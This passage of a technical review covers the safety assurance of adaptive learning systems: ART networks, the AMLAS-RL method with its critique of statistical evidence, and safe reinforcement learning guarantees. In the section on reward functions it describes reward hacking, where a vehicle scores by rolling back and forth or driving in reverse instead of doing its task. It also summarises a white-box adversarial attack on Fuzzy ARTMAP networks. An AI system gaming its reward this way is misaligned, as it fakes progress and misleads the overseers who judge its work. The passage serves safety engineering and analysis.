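The match value is also a poor measure of how familiar an input is. The box from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5) includes the corner (0.2, 0.5), which was not among the training inputs, but its match is 0.8, the same as for the two points the network learned. Every point inside a box has the same match, 1 minus the size of the box divided by *d*. So if a single sensor glitch created a category, the same glitch will match it perfectly when it recurs, while a category that has grown over thousands of good readings gives a lower value.

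Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, tested how easily an attacker can fool such networks. Fuzzy ARTMAP is the supervised version, in which each category carries one label. When the winning category has the wrong label during training, the network raises its vigilance just enough to reject that category, then finds another or creates a new one. The attacker in their main test could read all the weights and change each pixel of an image by a limited amount, from 5% to 35% of its range. On four image datasets, including handwritten digits and letters, the attack fooled ordinary Fuzzy ARTMAP networks 89% to 100% of the time.

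The defences Cairns and colleagues tried matter even in a warehouse with no attackers, because they are further examples of learning. Training the network on the altered images often roughly doubled the number of categories, and categories with different labels could come to overlap more and more. Cairns and colleagues prove that after one common form of this training, a wrong answer can have a higher match than a right one. An engineer therefore can't assume that a rejection threshold set before the training still works afterwards.

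Cairns and colleagues also insist on testing the final deployed network with attacks designed specifically for it, because some defences that withstood attacks borrowed from another model failed against tailored ones. This advice is sound for a network that stops learning before deployment, but a network that learns in service has no final version to test.

### Order, noise and wrong labels

The categories depend on the order in which the inputs arrive. For example, if the points (0.2, 0.3), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7) arrive in that order at a vigilance of 0.75, the first two share a category and the third gets its own. If they arrive in reverse order, (0.4, 0.5) shares a category with (0.6, 0.7) instead, and (0.2, 0.3) gets its own. If (0.2, 0.3) means "clear aisle" and (0.6, 0.7) means "person ahead", a vehicle treats (0.4, 0.5) as a clear aisle after the first order and as a person ahead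 after the second, so two vehicles that see the same events in a different order can behave differently.

More data doesn't necessarily bring the two orderings into agreement, because the boxes from early inputs never shrink. Brito da Silva and colleagues list order dependence as an open problem. *Towards Initialization-Agnostic Clustering with Iterative Adaptive Resonance Theory* (2025) addresses the related problem of sensitivity to starting conditions. During offline learning, engineers can shuffle the data, train many networks and measure how much their outputs differ. A vehicle in service receives its inputs in only one order, and an investigator needs a log that preserves that order to reproduce its network.

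Noise has a lasting effect for the same reason. Suppose a faulty sensor gives (0.45, 0.5), just outside the box from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5). The box stretches to a size of 0.45 and does not shrink back. This uses up half of the category's remaining 0.1 of growth, so genuine variation may later have to open new categories. A lower learning rate helps, but it also slows useful learning. With β = 0.1, a box moves a tenth of the way towards each new point, so a real change has to appear 22 times before the box has covered 90% of the distance. The same noise repeated 22 times would move the box just as far.

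Wrong labels may be worse. If a worker labels a crouching person as a pallet, Fuzzy ARTMAP may open a small category with that label. Since the choice formula favours small boxes, the category can keep winning in its part of the input range, and the learning rule has no step that deletes it. An ordinary network might lose the mistake as correct examples accumulate, but a system that can't forget needs somebody to find and remove it.

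Faulty categories can at least be found. Each category is a set of ranges, one for each input variable, so an engineer can look up which category produced a bad decision and delete or relabel it. An ordinary network usually has nothing comparable to delete, because its knowledge is spread across all its weights. However, the repair creates a new configuration baseline, and someone has to check how the deleted category handled other inputs.

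Learning can also be stable but useless. At a vigilance of 0, every input passes the test, so the network puts all inputs into one category. It meets both of the survey's conditions for stability but can't distinguish a person from an empty aisle.

### Measured against Kurd and Kelly's criteria

Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria for safety-critical networks. The criteria concern behaviour, so they are a good test of how useful ART's guarantees are as safety evidence. ART helps somewhat with three of them.

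| Criterion | What ART contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The network performs its intended function | Engineers can read each category as a set of ranges | Evidence that the categories fit the function |
| Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, even while it learns | Stored boxes never shrink | A guarantee that answers stay the same |
| It tolerates faulty inputs | The vigilance test can reject unfamiliar inputs | Protection from learning the fault, or from faults in only a few readings |
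| It produces no hazardous outputs | Nothing directly | Limits or monitors on the output |

Readability is important here because Kurd and Kelly want safety arguments based on a network's internal workings, and ART allows these. In *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007) likewise favour networks that represent knowledge in a form people can interpret.

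Kurd and Kelly's criterion for faulty inputs requires the network either to detect and suppress an input from outside the specified range, or to keep both its output and its weights in a safe state. ART's default behaviour is close to the opposite, because it stores an unfamiliar input as a new category. Kurd and Kelly treat the criterion as optional, depending on the application, but a vehicle with dirty sensors would certainly need it.

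The repeatability criterion may be too strict for any useful learner, because a valid response can become invalid when the world changes. If the warehouse replaces its floor, the vehicle's old braking response may be wrong, and the vehicle should unlearn it. An engineer could apply the criterion only to responses that must never change, such as stopping for people, but would have to identify those responses through a hazard analysis.

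### A network confined by hazard analysis

Kurd and Kelly later designed such a network, the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN). It builds on a fuzzy self-organising map, which stores knowledge as rules such as "if the engine speed is high and the temperature is moderate, set the fuel flow to about this value". Each rule applies to a degree, and the output blends the rules that apply. Before deployment, engineers analyse how the function could fail and turn the results into limits on its behaviour. In service, the network can tune its rules and generate new ones, but only within those limits.

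Each SCANN limit restricts what the controller may do, based on an analysis of the hazards of exceeding that limit, whereas ART's vigilance only sets how much the members of a category may differ, whatever the consequences of confusing them. Blending also suits control better than switching between categories does. ART's output changes abruptly when an input crosses from one category to another, and a jump in fuel flow could itself be dangerous.

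Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, applied the network to a jet engine, where it was meant to adapt as the engine wore out. They report cost and safety benefits, but the results come from a simulated engine.

A later paper from the same group, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd, Kelly and colleagues), acknowledges that the limits stay fixed while the network learns, so unexpected conditions can immediately make them invalid. Its example is surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can reduce thrust or destroy the engine. In normal flight, the safety objectives include a surge margin of 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature of 813 °C. If the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision, these change to 1% and 1,730 °C. In that emergency, a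 controller confined to the normal limits would protect the engine but might not provide enough thrust to save the aircraft.

The group also found it impractical for safety engineers to derive such limits for controllers with several inputs, which many real controllers have. Engineers also can't set the limits for one adaptive controller without considering the others, since the controllers for fuel flow, air intake and exhaust nozzle all affect the same engine.

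Kurd and colleagues propose letting the system revise its own limits in flight by predicting risk and planning a response. Their framework is conceptual, and much of the safety argument would depend on the software that makes the predictions. If that software is wrong, it can allow behaviour that the original limits prevented. Kurd and colleagues also note that even a correct revision might cause a sudden jump in the controls. For a hazard with a simple physical limit, such as the vehicle's speed near people, fixed limits seem the better choice.

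### ART in industry

In the 1990s Boeing used ART networks to retrieve existing part designs that resembled a new one, so that designers could reuse a part instead of drawing another. ART suited this task because it could learn new parts as the catalogue grew without retraining the whole system. This use provides little evidence about safety, because a bad match mainly wasted a designer's time.

Research at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has brought ART closer to use in machinery. *Continuous learning of contact episodes from proprioceptive sensors in industrial assembly scenarios* (Bargsten, Rakovitis et al., 2025) describes a robot arm that fits a brake drum over a wheel hub. The clearances are small, and the brake shoes may scrape the inside of the drum even during normal assembly. The robot has to distinguish this scraping from a jam so that, when the drum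 jams, it can back off and try again before the force becomes excessive.

Their software measures the force at the end of the arm, computes how fast it changes, and breaks short stretches of that signal into frequencies. An ART network then sorts the frequency patterns into categories. In the variant they used, each category is itself a small Fuzzy ART network, so it can take an irregular shape that no single box would fit. Through a systematic search, they chose a vigilance of 0.97 inside the small networks, a vigilance of 0.87 between them, and a learning rate of 0.70.

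In the reported test, the arm lifted and lowered the drum about ten times in some 400 seconds. The experimenters introduced a jam at 204 seconds, and the network flagged it as new. One success on one demand is very weak statistical evidence. Bargsten and colleagues say their method classifies accurately and adapts better than fixed thresholds, but they give no accuracy figure. They also acknowledge that the spike in force from this jam was plain to see in the raw signal, so a simple threshold might have caught it too.

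The published run contains only one jam, and a second would have been a more interesting test. The network had already stored the first jam as a category, so a similar jam should match that category and not count as new. The controller would then need a rule that this category means "stop and try again". Such a rule is possible because the software passes the category number to the controller along with any mismatch.

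The DFKI team is now connecting the network to an adaptive controller that will change its behaviour according to how uncertain the classification is. ART's output would then directly influence how the arm moves, so a safety case would have to cover the learned categories as well as the controller.

No certified safety function appears to rely on an ART network. The work of 2025 and 2026 consists of new algorithms, tests on standard data and laboratory demonstrations such as DFKI's. The easiest system to certify first would probably be a frozen ART network that detects unfamiliar inputs while conventional software controls the machine. Engineers could test one exact version, inspect every category in it and measure how often it misses unfamiliar inputs. They could also collect new patterns in service, check their labels and add them to the next version, though the network would no longer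 be learning online.

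## How is a reinforcement learning policy assured before deployment?

Engineers can freeze a reinforcement learning (RL) policy and test that exact version, just as they can with an ART network. But an ART network only sorts its inputs, while an RL policy chooses actions that affect which situation the system faces next. Engineers therefore have to specify and test the policy's behaviour over a whole journey. AMLAS-RL, a method from the University of York, sets out the steps for doing this. In its worked example, a simulated vehicle appears to meet its requirements in most tests, but the results are weaker evidence than they seem.

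### RL in formal terms

Researchers usually describe an RL problem as a Markov decision process. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, define it by its possible states, possible actions, transition probabilities, reward function and the probability of starting in each state. For the warehouse vehicle, a state might consist of its position, speed and distance to the nearest person, and the actions might be to accelerate, brake or turn. The transition probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. Braking 2.5 metres from a person leads to a safe stop on a dry floor, but perhaps not on a wet one. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the vehicle got there.

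A policy π gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Every step earns a reward *r*, and the return is the discounted total

*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over everything that chance might do.

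Both the discount and the average matter for safety. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps ahead counts for only about 37% of its full penalty. A policy that maximizes average reward may also accept rare harm. Suppose the long route always earns 9, while a shortcut earns 10 on 99 trips in 100 and −50 on the other, when the vehicle hits someone. The shortcut averages 9.4, so the optimal policy takes it. Constrained learning methods deal with this by limiting harm separately from the reward.

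### The reward function as a safety artefact

The policy takes the shortcut because of the values somebody chose for the reward function, not because of a malfunction, so those values need as much scrutiny as a safety requirement.

The reward function can also have loopholes that let the vehicle score well through behaviour the designers did not want, which is called reward hacking. Suppose the designers give the vehicle 1 point for every metre it moves towards its goal, but forget to deduct points when it moves away. A vehicle 10 metres from the goal earns 10 points by driving there, but 20 by rolling a metre forwards and back 20 times. Anyone watching only the score would think training was going well, even though the vehicle never delivers its pallet.

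*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), which introduced AMLAS-RL, gives a subtler example of reward hacking. A delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse. It would reach its goal and score well, but could endanger the goods, depending on how it carries them. Imrie and colleagues treat reward hacking as a possible sign that the safety requirements were too vague for anyone to write a suitable reward function. The remedy may then be to rewrite the requirements, not just add another penalty.

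### Requirements for a whole journey

AMLAS-RL adapts a six-stage assurance method for supervised learning set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). One example in the guidance is a network that draws boxes around pedestrians in camera images. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Testers can check this requirement one image at a time.

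A single action of an RL policy seldom has a right answer of this kind. Suppose the warehouse vehicle comes round a shelf at 2 metres per second and finds a person 1 metre ahead. Braking is the right action, but the vehicle needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the person anyway. The mistake was approaching the corner too fast, several actions earlier. A test that scored each action separately could pass the braking without detecting that mistake.

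Imrie and colleagues therefore analyse sequences of actions, which brings the requirements for the policy close to those for the whole system. The more the policy controls, the closer the two sets are. If it only steers a car, engineers still have to work out what its steering contributes to each hazard. If it controls everything, the requirements may be identical.

### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

The first stage, safety scoping, is the same as in AMLAS. Engineers describe the system and its environment, and decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. In the example from Imrie and colleagues, a two-wheeled vehicle delivers goods in a simulated area containing a goal, one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, where something such as radiation or magnetism could damage the goods. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep. The team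 analysed the hazards with HAZOP, a structured review of how a system might deviate from its intended behaviour, and set three requirements:

- The vehicle reaches its goal with energy left on at least 60% of missions.
- It is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps.
- It collides with the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions.

These limits are lenient enough for a demonstration, but nobody would accept a warehouse vehicle that hit something on one trip in ten.

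In the second stage, engineers translate the requirements into terms that the developers can use. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so the team passed the requirements on unchanged. It marked the second and third as violations that conflict with reaching the goal, so that the developers would know to penalise them. The hazard analysis found a substantial risk to the goods after about 20 timesteps *in total*, but the requirement as written can also mean 20 timesteps per visit. A vehicle that spends 15 timesteps in each of three zones would satisfy the second reading but accumulate 45. Principle 2 of the 4+1 principles, on preserving the intent of requirements, is supposed to prevent this kind of failure.

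AMLAS-RL differs most from AMLAS in the third stage, data management. In supervised learning, developers prepare separate datasets for training, internal testing and verification. RL has no fixed dataset, because the policy's own actions help determine which states it encounters. AMLAS-RL therefore replaces the datasets with three plans. The training plan includes the choice of simulator and when each practice run ends. The internal test plan covers the developers' own checks. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see, so they can't tune the policy to pass it.

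AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and in RL these properties apply mainly to the simulator. The simulator must reproduce real dynamics and sensor readings and cover the conditions the vehicle will meet, and training must visit those conditions often enough. The plans can't fully guarantee this because the reward function, which developers don't write until the fourth stage, also influences where the policy explores. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and leave it to future work.

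The fourth stage is model learning. The developers used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, an algorithm in which one network estimates the expected return of an action and another learns which actions to choose. They planned an initial 500 practice runs with everything placed at random. The vehicle earned reward for getting closer to its goal and lost 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

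These numbers make one collision as bad as 100 timesteps in unsafe zones, a trade-off that appears nowhere in the requirements. The penalty per timestep also stays the same after the 20-timestep limit. The policy couldn't have used that limit anyway, because its only inputs are 48 range readings to the goal, the zones and the obstacle, which don't show how long it has spent in the zones or how much energy it has left. It can learn to avoid zones in general, but it can't learn to avoid them more strongly after 19 timesteps inside them.

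The published formula also contains a sign error. It subtracts penalties that are already negative, which would turn them into bonuses, including 10 points for a crash. The same error in the code would have trained the vehicle to seek out collisions. The trained vehicle avoided the obstacle on most missions, so the error is probably only in the paper.

### What the tests found

The developers ran 1,000 random trials and judged that the policy met its requirements. In the fifth stage, verification, the independent team ran another 500 random trials and 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The team also used model checking, in which a program calculates the probability of each outcome from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.

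| Measure | Required | Internal test | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | No mission above 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues interpret the random trials and model checking as evidence that the vehicle met its requirements. But it failed the first two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so they recommend returning to the third stage and reconsidering all three plans. The example therefore ends without a finished safety case, and the sixth stage, deployment, remains hypothetical.

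In that stage, engineers would test the policy as part of the whole delivery system, including the tasks before and after each journey. They would log the sequence of states and actions leading up to each failure, because the last action alone may not explain it. If the log showed a particular dangerous action, they might add a shield, which replaces such actions with safe ones.

The tests near the obstacle are the most useful part of the example, because random trials could easily have hidden the problem. A verification team could also search for difficult conditions automatically. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a case study of a mobile robot, proposes using RL for this because it can maximise any reward, even when the system's workings are unknown. A tester can reward a second policy for causing hazards. Reward hacking is then almost an advantage, because it may reveal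 failures that nobody thought of.

### Do the results support the requirements?

A score of 60.2% is above the required 60%, but chance could easily account for the difference. For 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63%. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would score 60% or more in about a quarter of such tests. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 60%, the vehicle would have needed about 626 successes. If its true rate is 60.2%, the team would need roughly 160,000 trials to show that it meets the requirement.

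The same uncertainty applies to the failure near the obstacle. For 57.6% of 250 trials, the interval runs from about 51% to 64%, so the true rate could be above 60%. But a safety case has to show that the vehicle meets the requirement, and neither result shows this.

The evidence on time in unsafe zones is weaker still, because the team reported an average, while the requirement limits every mission to 20 timesteps. If 80% of missions spent 10 timesteps in the zones and the other 20% spent 40, the average would be 16, close to the published figure, but a fifth of missions would break the rule. An average above 20, as in the trials near the obstacle, proves that some missions broke it. For the other trials, the team should have reported how many missions exceeded 20 timesteps and by how much. Even 1,000 missions without a violation would support only the claim that fewer than about 0.3% break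 the rule, so the requirement should state a permitted rate.

The collision results are better. In the internal test, the 95% interval for the collision rate is about 6% to 9%, within the 10% limit. Near the obstacle, the measured rate was 7.6%, but there were fewer trials and the interval extends above 10%, so the third requirement is unproven there too.

In the internal test, about 32% of missions ended neither at the goal nor in a collision, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. Successful missions finished with 161 units left on average, having taken about 89 of the 250 timesteps, so the vehicle probably wasn't just a little slow on those that ran out of energy. It may have been going in circles or getting stuck, and the verification team should find out which before anyone retrains it.

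The transition probabilities used in model checking came from another 5,000 trials of the same policy in the same simulator, so model checking does not provide independent evidence. The mathematical model also includes the distance to the obstacle but not the direction. A vehicle 0.3 units from an obstacle is in the same state whether it is driving towards the obstacle or away from it, so the calculated probabilities may be wrong even if the program has no errors.

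The published formulas for model checking also swap two labels. The paper assigns 2 to a collision and 3 to reaching the goal, but its formulas require state 2 on at least 60% of missions and state 3 on no more than 10%. A vehicle that satisfied them would crash on most missions and rarely reach the goal. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this too is probably a printing error. But a model checker cannot detect that a formula expresses the wrong property. An easy safeguard is to run each formula on a few recorded missions with known outcomes, including a crash.

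### From the simulator to the floor

Simulation makes it much easier to collect enough evidence. A real device would take a long time to complete the 30,000 failure-free demands needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but a simulator may run them in days. The result depends on whether the simulator is accurate. Imrie and colleagues could treat their simulator as a perfect description of the vehicle because the vehicle existed only in simulation. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

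A policy that was safe in simulation can be dangerous in use, even if it hasn't changed, because the same action in the same state can lead to different results. Eilers and colleagues describe this as a shift in the transition probabilities. If the simulated floor was always dry, the vehicle may have learned to brake 2 metres from a person, which is too late on a wet floor. The policy produces an action in every state, however unfamiliar, so its output doesn't reveal the problem.

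One way to detect unfamiliar states is to train several policies and see whether they disagree. They should mostly choose the same action in familiar states and different actions in unfamiliar ones. But they may also disagree because two actions are equally good, such as passing a pillar on the left or on the right. Eilers and colleagues try to separate the two cases by subtracting the disagreement found in the most similar familiar state. They tested this in simplified grid worlds. They also point out that a detector reduces risk only if it responds accurately and early enough for the system to reach a safe state.

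### Other safety arguments for RL

AMLAS-RL does not say how to keep a policy safe while it changes in service. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, had already proposed a safety argument that does address this. Its top claim is that the RL system is acceptably safe, and it rests on four further claims:

- The system's current configuration is safe.
- When learning changes the configuration, the change introduces no new hazardous behaviour.
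- If the system can't change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The third claim is easy to overlook. A car that can no longer drive itself shouldn't necessarily hand over to its driver immediately, because handing over at high speed may be more dangerous than a few more seconds of automatic control.

Bragg and Habli propose a structure but leave others to supply the evidence. They doubt that designers should simply forbid a system to learn anything risky, because excessive limits might stop it from discovering the safest behaviour. They suggest letting it make mistakes in simulation, which again raises the question of whether the simulator is accurate. They also want the system to monitor itself for early signs that it is approaching an unsafe state, because accident statistics arrive too late. Their most ambitious idea, which they call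 "highly contentious", is a system that updates its own safety case as it learns. A system that has misjudged a hazard may well repeat the error in its safety case.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAFE-RL, a framework for RL in cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines under software control. SAFE-RL uses questions instead of claims because its developers worry that a conventional safety case encourages people to confirm what they already believe. The framework has 17 questions, grouped under readiness for the real world, risk management and human control, and each answer needs supporting evidence.

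Three specialists, two of them from the project, tried SAFE-RL on their own applications, two with small drones and one with small ground vehicles. One of its questions is whether the system can detect unfamiliar or adversarial situations. One specialist planned to measure how far each observation lies from the training data. Another admitted to having no complete answer and assumed that the drone already had "some sort of anomaly detection". The published table still gives that response a tick, which hides the gap the question exposed. SAFE-RL needs an independent reviewer who can reject an answer, much as AMLAS-RL has a separate verification team.

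The safety case for the Quanser QCar, a scale-model self-driving car, is an example of assurance that started after development. Other researchers had already trained the car to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights while up to three other cars drove across it. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) then applied three of the six AMLAS stages (scoping, requirements and deployment). The thesis argues that the other three (data, learning and verification) were very unlikely to add anything relevant. That is hard to accept for verification, because the safety case requires the car to avoid collisions at least 96% of the time, and someone has to check that it does.

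The evidence for this is the original researchers' results in four scenarios. If these were treated as four independent trials without a collision, they would support only a success rate above about 47%, with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate above 96% would take 74 such trials. Four scenarios also cover few of the situations the car could face. The car can turn left, turn right or go straight, and each of the other three cars can drive cautiously or aggressively at any of five speeds. These options alone give 3,000 combinations. Setting requirements after a system is finished is also risky, because developers may be tempted to choose a threshold they already know it meets.

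### If the policy keeps learning

Sivakumar describes AMLAS as mainly static and adds a third phase to the QCar method to analyse what each change affects. AMLAS-RL is static in the same sense, because its test results describe one trained policy. A drop of a quarter of a percentage point would take the simulated vehicle's measured success rate below 60%, which leaves almost no room for change.

With periodic retraining, the verification team can repeat its trials on each new version. The team should vary the conditions each time, or the developers will gradually learn what the hidden tests contain. With online learning, an algorithm like the one Imrie and colleagues used can update the policy at every timestep, so a single mission of 250 timesteps could produce 250 untested versions.

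Each update can also change where the vehicle goes, and therefore what it learns next. If the vehicle begins to avoid an aisle, it stops collecting data there, and its policy may be badly prepared when a blocked route forces it back. During development, engineers can correct this by including that aisle in the training plan, but in service the vehicle goes wherever its deliveries take it.

Engineers could keep the safety case up to date during operation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) is based on the premise that confidence in an argument about a machine-learning component has to change as evidence accumulates in service. Updating confidence would help if the floor became slippery and near misses increased. But if the policy is also changing, a steady confidence score may mostly reflect evidence from versions that are no longer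 in use.

Measuring reward also becomes safety-related when a policy learns in service. A simulator can calculate the exact distance to the goal and register every collision, but a real vehicle has to rely on sensors. If its bump sensor fails, collisions are no longer penalised, and a policy that is still learning may gradually stop avoiding them. The same fault would not change a frozen policy's behaviour unless the policy uses the bump sensor to choose its actions. Imrie and colleagues treat the reward function as part of training and set no requirements for measuring reward in service.

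## What do safe reinforcement learning methods guarantee while learning continues?

Safe reinforcement learning (RL) methods build the safety requirement into the learning process. Depending on the method, engineers can show that average harm stays near a limit, that the system explores only where a model predicts it is safe, or that a new policy is probably no worse than the old one. None of these guarantees means that the system is safe at every moment while it learns, and most rely on the assumption that the environment doesn't change.

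### Limits on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds costs to the usual description of an RL problem. Each step brings a reward *r* and a cost *c*, such as 1 for every timestep the warehouse vehicle spends too close to a person. The learner has to

maximise E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup>*r*<sub>t</sub>] while keeping E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup>*c*<sub>t</sub>] ≤ *d*,

where E means the expected value, γ is the discount factor and *d* is the limit. Each kind of harm can have its own cost and limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the safe policies as those that keep every expected cost within its limit, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces safe RL through this formulation.

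A policy that counts as safe because its average cost is within a limit can still have terrible individual runs, which are what safety requirements usually concern. If 99 runs have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 1,000, the average is 10, so the policy meets a limit of 10 even though one run's cost was 100 times that limit.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) constrains more than the mean cost. By Cantelli's inequality, a cost with mean μ and variance σ² exceeds its mean by *k* or more with probability at most σ² ÷ (σ² + *k*²). In the example, the variance is 9,900 and a cost of 1,000 is 990 above the mean, so its probability is at most 9,900 ÷ (9,900 + 990²), or 1%. The policy would fail a requirement that this bound stay below 0.1%. But the learner has to estimate the variance from its own runs, and 50 runs of this policy would probably include none that cost 1,000.

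### A price for violations

The usual way to solve the problem is to put a price λ on the cost. The learner maximises the Lagrangian,

*L* = expected reward − λ(expected cost − *d*),

and the algorithm raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that, for a general class of policies, the best λ gives the same optimal value as the original problem. Engineers therefore don't have to guess how many deliveries a collision is worth, as they do when they write penalties into the reward by hand. The proof doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find the solution, and the result can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain, as a counterexample in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows.

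The price also behaves badly during learning. Suppose the vehicle again chooses between a long route worth 9 and a shortcut worth 10, on which it hits someone on one trip in 100. Each collision now counts as a cost of 1 instead of lowering the reward, and the limit is 0.001 collisions per trip. If the vehicle takes the shortcut on a fraction *q* of trips, it earns 9 + *q* at a cost of 0.01*q*, so the best permitted policy uses the shortcut on one trip in ten. (Whether anyone should permit this is a question about the limit.) The Lagrangian is

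9 + *q* − λ(0.01*q* − 0.001).

When λ is below 100, this is highest if the vehicle always takes the shortcut, and when λ is above 100, it is highest if the vehicle never does. At exactly 100, every *q* gives the same value, so maximizing it does not make the vehicle take the shortcut on one trip in ten.

A learner that fully adapts to each new value of λ will therefore switch back and forth between the shortcut and the long route. When the vehicle always takes the shortcut, its collision rate is 0.009 above the limit and λ rises. When it always takes the long route, its collision rate is 0.001 below the limit and λ falls, a ninth as fast. The vehicle therefore uses the shortcut for about one update in ten, at ten times the permitted collision rate, even though its average over all the updates is exactly on the limit.

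The guarantee in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) applies to the mixture of all the policies tried, not to each one. This does no harm in a simulator, since engineers can pick one policy at the end and test it. But a system that learns in service has to run every policy it tries, including any that may violate the constraints.

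Practical algorithms show similar swings. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes multipliers that respond too late and then overshoot, so policies alternate between violating the constraint and being too cautious. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the classical method had a violation rate of about 90% during training on one simulated driving task. Two ways of adjusting λ borrowed from control engineering reduced the rate to 85% and 50%, but even 50% would be unacceptable on a warehouse floor.

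*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which allows a small violation of the limit, from strict feasibility, which allows none. It achieves strict feasibility by aiming for a tighter limit, but the constraint still applies to an average.

### Limits on each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced a method, CPO, that bounds how much cost each update can add. It keeps the new policy π′ close to the old policy π, so that data from the old one still predict the new one's cost. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes out the bound, which in slightly simplified notation is

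*J*<sub>c</sub>(π′) − *J*<sub>c</sub>(π) ≤ *A* ÷ (1 − γ) + [2γδ ÷ (1 − γ)²] × √(*D* ÷ 2).

*J*<sub>c</sub> is a policy's expected cost, and *A* is the average extra cost of the new policy's choices, estimated in states the old policy visits. *D* measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The last term accounts for the new policy reaching different states. δ is the largest change in expected future cost in any one state when the new policy chooses the next action.

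The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and *D* = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400δ. If the cost is at most 1 per timestep, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules nothing out once δ exceeds about 0.07. A δ of 0.5 is plausible if a single action can decide whether the vehicle hits someone. Keeping the last term below 1 would then require a *D* about 500,000 times smaller, and learning would hardly progress.

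According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, the bounds also leave out the error in estimating costs from a limited number of runs. CPO can still keep costs low in practice, but engineers would have to show this by experiment.

### Exploring from a known safe region

Safe exploration starts with a region where engineers already know how to keep the system safe and extends it as data accumulate. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, credit Berkenkamp and colleagues with a version that provides safe updates at every iteration. It uses a learned model of the system and a Lyapunov function *V*, an energy-like quantity that falls as a stable system settles. The learned model is a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation is small near existing data and grows further away.

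A recent version, in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), starts with a simple known model and uses the Gaussian process to learn what that model misses. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates how fast *V* would change under each possible control, according to the combined model.
2. It adds a margin of β standard deviations, in case the model is wrong.
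3. It chooses the control closest to that of an ordinary controller for which *V* still falls fast enough with the margin included.
4. It applies the control, measures the result and adds the measurement to its data.

In the warehouse, this could let the vehicle benefit from learning while keeping its safety margin. Suppose it initially allows 3 metres to stop for a person, which is enough even if it brakes at only 1 m/s². Its model then estimates a braking rate of 2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting three standard deviations gives a cautious estimate of 1.1 m/s², so the vehicle can safely plan for a stopping distance of 2.8 metres. When more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the cautious estimate rises to 1.7 m/s² and the distance falls to 2.2 metres.

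The guarantee is that *V* behaves as required throughout the experiment with a stated probability. This probability is calculated by adding up the chance at each step that the true behaviour lies outside the margin. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. To keep the total chance below 1%, the chance at each step must be below about 1 in 29 million. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that requires a margin of about 5.4 standard deviations instead of three, which increases the 2.2 metres to about 2.4.

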